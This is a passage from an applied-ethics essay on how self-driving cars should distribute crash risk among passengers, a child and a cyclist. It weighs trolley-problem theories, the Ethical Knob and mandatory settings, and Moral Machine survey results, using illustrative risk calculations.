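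Another argument is that people may give priority to those close to them. A father may rescue his daughter from a river before he rescues a stranger, and most people would think less of him if he tossed a coin to decide. But he may not push a bystander into the river to keep her afloat. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović illustrates this limit with a pizza delivery driver. A customer can presume that the driver agrees to bring the pizza, but not that he agrees to be run over so that the customer's car avoids hitting a truck.

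Bracanović concludes that selfish settings use other people merely as means. That fits his own example, in which the driver's body stops the car, better than it fits braking towards the child. When the car brakes, the passenger gains nothing from the child's presence and would be better off if the road were clear. Braking in the lane therefore needs less justification than steering at a bystander, though the child may be hurt just as badly.

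### A car with nobody in it

If the car in the street scene is an empty taxi, the arguments for protecting the occupants no longer apply, and only the vehicle is left to protect. The totals become 0.09 for braking, 0.01 for hitting the van and 0.07 for steering into the cyclist's lane. Uncertainty about the swerve matters much less, because hitting the van is now better than braking as long as it lowers the chance of hitting the child even slightly below 0.9. An empty car can also hit a wall at a speed that would be unacceptable with someone inside.

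Germany's transport ministry has similarly said that in an unavoidable accident the software must choose the action that hurts people least, even if it destroys property (Insurance Journal, 2017).

Property still matters when no person is in danger. A reader of *The Tunnel Problem* pointed out that a car that always wrecks itself to avoid a pedestrian might do the same for a sheet of paper blowing across the road, and that people might start throwing boxes in front of such cars for sport. The wreck is a loss to the owner and could hurt someone the sensors missed. If two paths are equally safe for people, the car can reasonably take the one that would be cheaper to repair. Accepting a noticeable risk to the child to save on repairs is hard to defend.

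### Who sets the priority

Jason Millar wanted passengers to decide for themselves. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a device that would let them. In its simplest form, the knob has three settings: an altruistic one that favours other people, an egoistic one that favours the passenger, and an impartial one in between. If the passenger's life is not at stake, the setting makes no difference and the car minimises deaths. Parents could turn the knob towards egoism when a child is on board.

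Real crashes involve probabilities, so the authors also describe a knob that turns continuously. The passenger's life gets a weight x between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and takes the path with the lower result. At x = 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as the other person's. If swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing the other person, the results are

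$$\text{swerve: } 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30 \qquad \text{straight: } 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$$

and the car swerves. If the other person's chance of dying is only 0.7, going straight scores 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would have swerved.

At an extreme setting such as x = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal and think each legal system should set a limit on selfishness. They also expect selfish passengers to pay higher insurance premiums, but a premium compensates the victim's family afterwards and does nothing for the victim. Even moderate settings can be troubling. In the street scene, counting the passenger's risk 1.8 times is enough to send the car towards the cyclist.

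Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller reject the knob and argue that the state should impose one setting on every car. Bracanović quotes their rule as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They think a mandatory setting is in each person's own interest, because free choice leads to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on Pan's article, outlines an example with three people in two cars. One car carries one person and the other carries two, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the seats. Suppose the people in one of the cars must die, and either car is equally likely to be the one that decides who dies. If both cars minimise harm, only the person travelling alone dies. If both are selfish, the deciding car saves its own occupants, so one or two people die, with an average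 of 1.5. Each person's chance of dying is 1/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

The same assumptions give the results when one person, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, chooses differently from the others. The table shows her chance of dying:

| | Others minimise harm | Others are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna minimises harm** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna is selfish** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

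Whatever the others do, Johanna lowers her risk by 1/6 if she chooses the selfish setting. The others have the same incentive, so all three end up with a risk of 1/2, when each could have had a risk of 1/3 if they had all chosen the unselfish setting. Anyone who chooses the unselfish setting alone raises her own risk to 2/3. Making that setting compulsory removes the selfish option and leaves everyone safer.

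This works because Johanna is as likely as anyone else to be in the unlucky seat. Conflicts between passengers and pedestrians are less symmetrical. Counting only the risks to the passenger and the child in the street scene, someone who is sometimes one and sometimes the other has a lower average risk from hitting the van only if they are the passenger in less than about 70% of such encounters. Someone who goes everywhere by car would be safer if all cars braked in their lanes. A compulsory setting is then no longer in every motorist's interest, so the case for it has to rest on fairness to pedestrians.

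The surveys are also a problem for the compulsory setting, since this kind of regulation cut respondents' stated likelihood of buying a car from 59 to 21. Gogoll and Müller can reply that these respondents were mistaken about their own interests, but that mistake would still keep them from buying the cars. Combining the two proposals, by letting passengers choose within a narrow range set by law, would partly address this, though any selfish setting in that range would bring back some of the prisoner's dilemma.

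Bracanović thinks a personal setting is selfish and a compulsory one overrides people's moral judgment, so cars should have no rules for choosing one life over another. Krügel argues that automated cars distribute risk among road users whether or not anyone writes such a rule, and that a simple instruction to brake does not avoid the question. In the street scene, a car without a rule would presumably brake but stay in its lane, heading towards the child.

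## Duties not to harm people outside the vehicle

Many people would find it easier to defend a car that brakes in its lane and hits the child than one that steers at the cyclist, even if the cyclist's chance of injury were a little lower than the child's. Whether they are right depends on what the company behind the car owes to people outside the car, and on whether hitting someone already in the way counts as harming them or only as failing to save them.

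### Harming and failing to help

Foot distinguished negative duties, such as the duty not to kill or rob, from positive duties, such as the duty to look after one's children. Negative duties are generally stricter. A parent may not murder someone to get food for their starving children, although the duty to feed them is about as strict as a positive duty can be.

Foot used this to explain why two cases differ. A judge may not execute an innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages, yet the driver of a runaway tram may steer towards one man to avoid killing five. The judge would break a negative duty in order to carry out a positive one. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he has negative duties on both sides, and Foot thinks he should "do the least injury he can".

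Judith Thomson argued in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) that a human driver who stays on course and hits people does not merely let them be hurt. In her example, a car's brakes fail with five people ahead, and the driver can continue, steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, quotes her verdict that a driver who just takes his hands off the wheel, and so runs over the five, "cannot at all plausibly insist that he merely lets them die". If the same is true of self-driving cars, a car that brakes in its lane but still hits a child harms the child rather than only letting the child be hurt.

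These options are close to A, C and B in the street scene. If the company is in the driver's position, braking into the child counts as injuring the child, and Foot's advice is to do the least injury. On the illustrative figures, the company should then choose hitting the van (0.046). Without the van, it should choose steering towards the cyclist (0.072) over braking (0.091), because Foot's rule for drivers gives the cyclist no special protection.

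Since nobody is at the wheel, however, the company may be more like the bystander in Thomson's 1985 article, who finds a switch beside the track. If the bystander does nothing, he fails to save the five but does not drive the trolley into them. On this view, B and C would still injure someone, while A would only fail to save the child. A strict duty not to harm would then favour braking.

The company looks more like a driver to me than to its engineers, perhaps, 

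a pedestrian might say, because it put the car on the street and its software does the steering. The engineers can answer that they made their choices months earlier and do nothing at the moment of the crash. Kamm has a case that fits them. A trolley driver is thrown clear and lands beside a switch. At that moment he would only be letting the five die, but he started the trolley, so he will have killed them if he leaves the switch alone. Kamm thinks he may turn it, and suggests amending Foot's rule so that a person may kill in order not to become the killer of others.

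That permission has limits. Thomson imagined a surgeon whose own carelessness has ruined the organs of five patients. If they die, he will have killed them, but he still may not cut up a healthy man to save them. Similarly, a company that has endangered a child can't use that fact to justify harming just anyone to save the child.

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard doubts that anyone can yet settle how the distinction applies to driverless cars. She imagines Bob, who has a snakebite and must get to hospital. It would be wrong for him to clear the road by pushing a boulder down a slope onto Victor. But if the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, Bob may drive on instead of blocking it with his car. She thinks the cases differ because only pushing the boulder imposes on what belongs to Victor.

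Because the immediate agent in a driverless car is a machine, Woollard argues that the classification depends on unresolved debates about machine agency and on the conditions under which companies may put such cars on the road. Society may have to negotiate the distinction instead of discovering it. If so, there is a good case for holding the company to a driver's duties, since it could otherwise escape them by removing the driver.

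### Thomson changes her mind

In 1985 Thomson thought a bystander could turn a trolley away from five people and onto one workman, but by 2008 she had changed her mind. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) reconstructs her later argument, in which the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not require him to die for the five, but if he is unwilling to do so, he may not make the workman die for them, and he should let the five die. Thomson extends this to the ordinary case, where the bystander cannot sacrifice himself. She argues that most people would refuse to die for the five if given the choice, and that even someone willing to die has no right to sacrifice a workman who has not agreed.

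Shaver replies with a case where the cost is smaller. Suppose you would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. Your refusal reflects badly on you, but you should still blacken someone else's toenail if that is the only way to save the five. Kamm adds that you may shield the five even if you know the trolley will bounce off the shield towards someone else, and even if you would not shield them if it would bounce towards you. Both replies seem right. Being unwilling to bear a cost does not show that it is wrong to impose it on someone else, so Thomson needs another reason to protect the workman.

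Even after her reversal, she held that a driver must turn the trolley towards the one person, because he would otherwise kill five, and that he should turn it onto himself if he can. Hölzer treats the reversal as a precedent for giving up on redirecting vehicles altogether, but the reversal supports that conclusion only if the company counts as a bystander rather than a driver.

### Steering towards the cyclist

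In her 1985 article, Thomson also argues that you may make something that already threatens several people threaten fewer, as long as the means you use do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. For example, you may divert poisonous fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one, but you may not save the five by a process that releases new fumes into the other room. You also may not push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, because pushing him infringes his rights even if the trolley misses him.

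Manoeuvre C redirects a danger in this sense, because the car that threatened the child now threatens the cyclist. It does not use the cyclist as a means. Thomson's test for that is whether the plan would still work if the person vanished, and C would work better if the cyclist were not there. (She doubted that the test settles much, because she would also let a bystander turn a trolley onto a looping track where a man's body is needed to stop it.) The weak point in this defence of C is that Thomson's permission covers moving a threat from more people to fewer, and C moves it from one person to another.

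Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, protect the cyclist more directly. They argue that software must distinguish people "involved" in an impending crash from those who are not. They also criticise Gogoll and Müller's case for minimising harm, which assumes that each person is equally likely to end up in any position. The philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever that person's organs would save two or more patients. If each death saves two people, the lottery roughly halves everyone's chance of dying for lack of an organ. Hardly anyone welcomes the lottery, although people who reason only about their own chances should.

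Hübner and White offer two explanations of what is wrong with harming uninvolved people to save involved ones. Drawing on Foot, they suggest that uninvolved people have a negative right to be left alone, while involved people have only a positive right to help. This is hard to reconcile with Foot's treatment of the tram driver, who would injure the people ahead of him and so owes them more than help. Drawing on Thomson, they alternatively suggest that everyone has a claim against interference, but uninvolved people have a stronger one. This explanation fits the case of a car that would injure the child if it stayed in its lane.

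An uninvolved person's stronger claim not to be harmed can still be outweighed. The workman on the side track is uninvolved, yet everyone Thomson asked in 1985 would have let a trolley driver heading for five people turn towards him. Kamm agrees, and would let a bystander redirect the trolley too. But she thinks even the driver may not save the five by toppling a man into the trolley's path or by stopping it with a bomb that kills someone nearby. She also thinks the person on the side track may send the trolley back if he can, so he does not have to accept being killed just because others may redirect it towards him.

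If five children stood in the road, each with the risks in the table, braking would have a total risk of about 0.45 and steering towards the cyclist (C) about 0.11. A driver could then have a strong case for C. With one child, C lowers the total by only 0.019, and that advantage disappears if the chance of hitting the cyclist is above about 0.4. That gain is too small and uncertain to justify endangering someone who was safe. Lawlor (2022) asks how one could forbid automated vehicles to swerve while allowing the trolley driver to turn. Part of the answer is that the trolley driver's gain is large and certain, a net four lives saved.

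### Steering into the van

These theories differ most on manoeuvre B. A person driving alone who chose it would be accepting a risk to herself, and Thomson's 2008 view implies that she should do so when the alternative is to kill others. In the driverless car, someone else makes that choice for the passenger, who also has a claim against injury and has not been asked whether she agrees.

If the company has a driver's duties, B is fairly easy to defend. The company's negative duties to the child and the passenger conflict, and B causes less injury. B also does not use the passenger as a means, since an empty car would stop against the van just as well. Hölzer describes a superficially similar case from a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair. An empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small car with one passenger into its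 path. Paulo and Kirchmair think that would be wrong. Their case differs from B because the small car endangered nobody, while the passenger in B is in the car that threatens the child.

A critic could instead compare B with Kamm's bomb, because the car protects the child by causing a second collision that injures the passenger. Whether that collision is a new danger or the old one redirected depends on how we describe it. Calling it the old danger seems more natural, because the passenger's injuries would come from the car's own speed, which was already endangering the child.

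Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* describes a trolley taking a patient to hospital, with someone trapped on the track ahead. The driver must stop, even though the patient will then die. This shows that even a passenger's need for lifesaving care does not justify running someone over. It does not settle B, however, because the patient dies of injuries she already had, while B would injure the passenger.

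If the company is a bystander, B harms one person to help another and is much harder to justify. Shaver's toenail example shows that even a bystander may impose a small enough harm. B raises the passenger's risk of serious injury by 0.035 and lowers the child's by 0.08. The reduction is more than twice the increase, but this difference is far smaller than the one between five lives and a toenail. Justifying B would require a further reason why the passenger should bear the added risk.

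### Who brought the danger

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, supplies one. He argues that people who create a dangerous situation should bear more of the danger, even if they are not to blame for it. A person is responsible in his sense if she meets three conditions:

- she was in a position to know that her action carried a real risk of creating such a situation;
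- she could have done something else at reasonable cost;
- she acted voluntarily.

Kauppinen argues that anyone who can direct the danger should, other things being equal, move it from people who are not responsible for it to people who are. If nobody is responsible, the aim should be to minimise total expected harm, ignoring harms too minor to weigh against the most serious ones.

Kauppinen illustrates this with three students who race home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where a man is walking back from lunch. He thinks the driver must not steer at the man, even to save three people. If the three are instead marathon runners whom a misleading sign has sent onto a road open to traffic, they had no way of knowing the danger, and the driver should steer towards the man. If they are fleeing a terrorist attack, they are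 also excused, because they had no reasonable alternative.

Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to the owner of a self-driving car that goes out of control near a sunbather in a park. The owner has maintained the car well and done nothing wrong, but he chose to travel in a machine he knew could endanger people, while she was only lying in the sun. Kauppinen concludes that a programmer with no special duty to either of them should make the car crash into a ravine with its owner. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that the owner did nothing that other users don't do and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame, but someone still has to bear the harm, and it is fairer for the person who took the risk to do so.

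This argument is weaker when the passenger is in a taxi. She chose the journey, and without her the car might not have been on that street, but she did not choose its speed or software and cannot maintain it. Kauppinen borrows the idea that users resemble managers, who share responsibility for what their staff do, but a taxi passenger does not manage the car. The company is far more responsible than she is, yet it can bear only financial losses, not the physical risk of a crash.

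Because an owner's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering the owner and a 1/5 chance of endangering the other person. If the car in the street scene chose between B and A with those odds, the passenger and the child would face nearly equal risks, 0.029 and 0.026, but the total would rise from 0.046 to 0.055. It is hard to see why the child should accept more than twice the risk she would face under B to reduce the passenger's risk so slightly.

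Duties to people outside the vehicle also face a commercial obstacle. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) expresses doubt that firms will comply with ethical restrictions that reduce their profits, since they usually base their decisions on what customers want. A rule that puts paying customers at greater risk would likely be one of those restrictions.

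### Whether the child is at fault

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, expects most such dilemmas to begin with someone breaking the traffic rules. He finds it questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those who caused the danger. His objection is reasonable in the case of the racing students. A five-year-old who runs into the road has also caused the danger, but she is more like the lost marathon runners, because she may know the rule about stopping at the kerb without being able to judge a car's speed or remember the rule when her ball rolls away. German civil law similarly does not hold children under ten liable for damage in a motor accident unless they caused it on purpose.

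Responsibility grows gradually with age. A 14-year-old who runs out on a dare meets all three of Kauppinen's conditions to some degree, so his theory would count against steering towards the cyclist or, perhaps, into the van. With the five-year-old, the careless person may be an adult who let go of her hand. That adult is not in the car's path under any of the three manoeuvres, so none of them can shift the danger to the person at fault.

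Kauppinen's theory protects people who did not create the danger. If the child is young, it therefore favours B, because the passenger is the only one of the three who might be even slightly responsible. If B were impossible, the child and the cyclist would be equally innocent, and he would minimise harm between them. That could send the car towards the cyclist, which Hübner and White want to prevent because their theory protects people who were not already in danger.

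A planner would also have to tell one kind of runner from another. Kauppinen thinks people do this fairly well and that cars in the near future will not. He suggests that human drivers might take over in places where cars often meet pedestrians, though he admits this would probably cause more accidents overall. He overrates human drivers here. In the street scene, a child chasing a ball and a child running from a dog look the same for the first half second, and the dog may still be behind the van. A driver would react by reflex, without considering why the child was running.

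Misjudging fault would also be worse than not judging it at all, since the car would be sent towards a frightened child on the grounds that she had been careless. It is therefore sensible to leave the child's fault out of the decision. Kauppinen's rule about the passenger avoids this problem because the car can detect that the passenger is on board without assessing anyone's state of mind.

Katherine Evans and colleagues propose a theory that depends less on fault. All road users have claims on how the vehicle behaves, and the vehicle has to respond to each claim according to its strength. If being unprotected makes a claim stronger, the child and the cyclist come before the passenger. That supports B without judging who caused the danger, though it does not help to choose between A and C. Engineers can write such differences as priorities, or give responsibility its own term in a cost function.

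### When every journey carries a risk

The duties discussed so far concern people whom the car will probably hit, but almost everything a car does carries a tiny chance of injuring someone. An interviewee in Pacific Standard's *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?* says that engineers could build in a rule such as "never do anything that harms a person". A rule that covered any chance of harm would prevent the car from driving at all, while one that covered only harm that is certain would let it steer at the cyclist, who has a 70% chance of escaping.

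Most philosophers assume that driving is permissible. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) points out that they would sooner reject a theory of risk that ruled out driving than ask whether driving might sometimes be wrong. They then have to explain how a strict duty not to kill can allow an activity that is sure to kill some people.

One reply is that a risk breaches the duty only above some threshold. Thomson's work suggests that the threshold is well below certainty, since she thought it unfair for a bystander to impose even a 0.5 risk of death on someone by tossing a coin. But small risks add up. If each journey has a probability p of seriously injuring someone, the probability of at least one such injury in N independent journeys is

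$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Suppose each journey has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone. A person who makes two journeys a day for 50 years has a 3.6% chance of seriously injuring someone. A company that runs five million journeys has a 99.3% chance, although each journey is just as safe. If the risk threshold applies to single journeys, the company is allowed to run a service that is practically certain to injure people. If it applies to the company's total, splitting the company into a hundred smaller ones would satisfy it without making anyone safer.

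It makes more sense to limit each person's total risk from traffic in a year. A child on a busy street could then object that her risk was too high, however many companies had contributed to it. But such a limit is little help in an emergency, because each of the three manoeuvres exposes someone to a risk of at least 3.6%, far above any sensible limit for everyday traffic.

Another reply is that the duty weakens as the probability of harm falls. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but it risks turning the duty into one more quantity to add up, so that enough small benefits could outweigh a serious injury. Kauppinen's rule about minor harms is meant to prevent that. He says that a driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or start a rockslide that will crush a thousand parked cars should start the rockslide. Applied strictly to ordinary traffic, however, the rule would forbid even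 driving to a restaurant, because most journeys save people only time or effort, and the rule never lets such benefits outweigh a death. Permitting these journeys requires counting a tiny chance of death as much less serious than death itself, which again allows small benefits to be added up and weighed against serious harms.

A third reply appeals to reciprocity. Drivers endanger one another about equally, and each gains from being allowed to drive. This argument works well between two cars but badly for the child, who poses almost no danger to the people in the car because it is so much heavier than she is, and the cyclist is in much the same position.

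In 2003 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed replacing the idea of an exchange of equal risks with a test of fairness, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A child doesn't drive, but she benefits from ambulances, deliveries and lifts to school, and she would benefit from automated cars if they hit fewer children. The test is harder to meet for a child whose family has no car and who lives on a road that other people use as a short cut. She faces more of the danger and gets less of the benefit, and a good average for the whole city doesn't justify her exposure.

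Under Hansson's test, risk is a matter of how a society arranges its traffic. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez take a similar view in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*. They argue that the values in a car's software are a political question about what "we" should do, while an individual driver faces a moral question about what "I" should do. They also mention a 2019 talk in which Kamm argued against treating self-driving car crashes as trolley problems.

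Benefiting everyone can't be enough to justify a system, because that test would also approve Harris's organ lottery. Hansson also requires the system to be equitable, and much depends on what "equitable" rules out. A policy of steering towards cyclists whenever a child runs out might still make each cyclist safer overall, if cars steered away from cyclists often enough at other times. The cyclist in the street scene could accept this and still object that the car had posed no danger to him until it turned.

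## What the public prefers, and whether it should count

Under Hansson's test, a system of risk-taking has to be fair to everyone exposed to it. People disagree about what is fair on the road, and several research teams have asked members of the public what they would want the cars to do.

### The Moral Machine

The largest of these surveys is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*). Visitors saw a picture of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and chose which of two groups it would kill and which it would spare. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included children, doctors, criminals and pets. Visitors had no way to say that the car should treat the two groups alike.

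Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was random, and the other 12 tested six traits, two dilemmas for each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because these factors varied independently, the team could estimate the effect of one by averaging over the others. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

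The result for each factor is a difference between two probabilities. Participants were 0.49 more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones, which corresponds to choosing the young about 75% of the time and the elderly 25%. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine differences:

| Participants tended to spare | Difference in probability |
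|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.58 |
| more characters over fewer | 0.51 |
| the young over the elderly | 0.49 |
| pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| people of higher status over lower | 0.35 |
| the fit over the less fit | 0.16 |
| women over men | 0.12 |
| pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| those whom the car spares by staying on course | 0.06 |

The preference most relevant to steering into the van, for pedestrians over passengers, is small, at roughly 55% to 45%. The figure for age is less relevant than it looks, because it compares the young with the elderly, and the passenger and the cyclist may both be 30. When a character appeared alone, the probability that participants would spare a girl was only 0.15 higher than for an adult. A child who steps out from behind a parked van also looks rather like a jaywalker, which would have counted against her. The car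 in the street scene has working brakes, so it can stay in its lane and slow down a great deal, an option the website did not offer.

The visitors were people who had heard of the website and chose to play. Because they made so many decisions, the standard error on the age figure is only 0.0008, but that measures chance variation and doesn't account for who took part. Awad and colleagues accept this, and suggest that their sample resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who may buy driverless cars first. They also compared groups by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion among the 492,921 participants who filled in a questionnaire, and no group reversed any of the nine preferences. A more representative sample would therefore probably change the size of the preferences more than their direction, unless people who stay away from such websites differ in some way that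 the questionnaire didn't cover.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were. Three clusters emerged:

- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern one, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

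The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was slight and about the same in all three clusters.

Participants from collectivist cultures, which stress respect for older people, showed less preference for sparing the young. Those from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, presumably because they see more people break the rules. These patterns suggest that the answers reflect real differences between the participants' societies. But the number of respondents ranged from 101 in one country to 448,125 in another, so the global averages mostly describe the countries with the most respondents. Hölzer notes that too few people in African countries took part for an African cluster to emerge.

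He also raises a practical problem. If preferences count and differ by country, manufacturers may need different software for each country, and a car could then treat a child differently after crossing a border. This problem is smallest for the choice between child and passenger, where the clusters hardly differ, partly because none of them has a strong preference.

### An option to treat people equally

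Forced-choice surveys can reveal prejudices that people don't want self-driving cars to act on. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well show a racial bias, but that would not mean people want cars that discriminate by race.

A study of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble the two populations, tested whether people would prefer a car to treat both groups equally. A random half had to say which of two groups the car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other half could also choose equal treatment. In the first half, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of the second half chose to treat the sexes equally. Saving children over elderly people had the support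 of 96.1% of the first half and 22.2% of the second, where 77.3% chose equal treatment.

Awad and colleagues, of the Moral Machine team, replied that the wording favoured the new third option. The first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, so some people may have picked it because nobody seemed to die. They suggested an equally accurate alternative, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring age fell to 61.1%, so the wording had clearly mattered, but this was still a majority. Another 38.8% would save the young.

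Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after the dilemmas, adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Users could set any slider to the midpoint. Most still favoured the young, but on social status the most common position was now equality. Each slider started at the position implied by the user's earlier choices, which weakens this evidence. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves.

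#### Saving the greater number

Published accounts conflict on whether the public wants self-driving cars to save the larger number of people. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, treat the wish to protect the larger group as perhaps their most important finding. They write that in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6% would save more lives and 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer reads the study's supplement as showing the reverse, with 81.6% preferring equal treatment. If that reading is correct, Paulo and Kirchmair's book loses a central piece of its evidence.

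Hölzer is almost certainly wrong that support for saving more lives fell to 18% in the second study. In the first, according to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 60.0% would save more lives and 39.7% chose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray write that the second study differed substantially from the first only on lawfulness, which they could hardly have written if support for saving more lives had fallen that far. The Moral Machine team, who had every reason to read the supplement closely, also note that the second study's wording made equal treatment less popular on half of the questions. If Hölzer were right, equal treatment would have become twice as popular on this question.

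Most people seem to want a car to save five people rather than one. The street scene has one person on each side, so this preference helps decide that case only if people would extend it from counting people to adding up risks.

#### What "equally" could mean

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) distinguish impartiality from the rule a car uses to decide where to steer, which the earlier surveys had conflated. Impartiality requires only that personal traits not influence the decision. The car still needs a rule for deciding, such as staying on course, choosing at random or saving the greatest number, all of which are impartial.

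A respondent who ticked "treat equally" could have meant any of three kinds of impartial car, and the child's risk in the street scene differs greatly between them. A car that stays in its lane brakes towards the child, who faces a risk of 0.09. A car that minimises total risk steers into the van, and the child's risk is 0.01. A car that picks among the three manoeuvres at random gives the child an average risk of about 0.037, the cyclist 0.02 and the passenger 0.013.

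Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman therefore replaced the vague third option with a definite rule. They gave 102 people nine dilemmas in which a car had to run over one of two people, who differed in age, gender or social status. The third option was either to stay on course, to choose at random or to alternate between the two kinds of victim. When staying on course was offered, 76% chose it, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation. Support for impartiality was 90% on gender and 74% on status, but only 41% on age.

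| Study | Third option | Save the young | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | none | 96.1% | – |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | treat both equally | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | decide without considering personal features | 38.8% | 61.1% |
| Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman | follow a stated rule | 58.8% | 41.2% |

With 102 participants, the last figure could easily be anywhere from about 32% to 51%, so it is doubtful that a majority favours the young. But support for ignoring age is fairly clearly lower when people can see what the car would do instead. Staying on course may also be popular only in some situations. The same paper describes a car about to hit a mother and her child. The car can swerve to save either one, but not both. Staying on course would kill them both, and few people would insist on the rule then.

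### From certain deaths to risks

In all of these dilemmas, the victims are certain to die and the car identifies them without error. Awad and colleagues concede that these assumptions are technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

It also hides the quantity that a planner would need. Someone who saves a child rather than an adult has shown that the child counts for more, but not how much more. Suppose a respondent counts the child's risk w times as much as an adult's. On the illustrative figures, the results for braking and for hitting the van are

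$$\text{brake: } 0.09w + 0.001 \qquad \text{van: } 0.01w + 0.036$$

The van has the lower result even when w is 1, so a preference for children doesn't change the choice. It could matter if the swerve were unreliable. If the car still had a 0.7 chance of hitting the child after swerving, the van's result would be 0.07w + 0.036, which is lower than the result for braking only if w is above 1.75. We can't tell from forty million forced choices whether the public's w is 1.2 or 5.

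Surveys about risk can get closer. Krügel's German participants were willing to take on some risk for other road users, which gives some support to steering into the van. But this is far from showing exactly how much risk they would accept to spare others a given amount, and people may be more willing to accept a slight risk for others in ordinary traffic than a 4% chance of serious injury.

Some philosophers would set aside emergency dilemmas altogether. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues discuss two of them, Himmelreich and Roff, who think everyday situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic, deserve more attention. Roff points out that a real car makes a long sequence of decisions under uncertainty, whereas a trolley case involves a single decision with known results. On this view, it is more useful to ask the public how slowly a car should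 pass a parked van when nobody is in sight.

### Whether preferences should count

Awad and colleagues argue that public preferences matter in practice, because even a good solution from ethicists will be useless if citizens reject it and keep the cars off the road. They also predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma. But these are reasons to know what people think and to explain decisions to them, and they apply just as well when people are mistaken. Awad told Inside Science that experts don't have to cater to preferences they find problematic. One such preference appears in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, where the transport researcher Noah Goodall mentions the participants who put dogs ahead of criminals.

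The philosopher John Harris rejects using public preferences to settle the question. He compares it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking what people would like the answer to be, and complains that the Moral Machine's participants clicked without information or thought, as if playing a computer game. *Programming away human rights and responsibilities* accepts that the Moral Machine data are philosophically useful but argues that basing principles for cars on them would violate human rights law and human dignity.

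Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply to Harris that majorities are not always right, but neither are moral philosophers, whose intuitions research has not shown to be more reliable than anyone else's. They add that a democracy may change its laws to reflect what people want, within constitutional limits. They make an exception for majorities that act against a minority. For example, if 70% of a population were elderly and voted to save the elderly, the vote would show little about what is right.

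Their answer addresses Harris's appeal to expertise better than his complaint that respondents click without thinking. Support for saving children was 96% in one random half of a sample and 22% in the other, depending on whether a third option was available, so many respondents probably had no settled view. A survey that gave people time, explanations and realistic risks would deserve more weight.

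Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues offer a different reason to involve the public. They treat the values in a car's software as a political question, so they let each community choose and rank its own goals. If they are right, Japan and Colombia could adopt different rules without either being mistaken. But their theory gives little protection to people the community overlooks, and small children, who have the most at stake in this case, don't vote or answer surveys.

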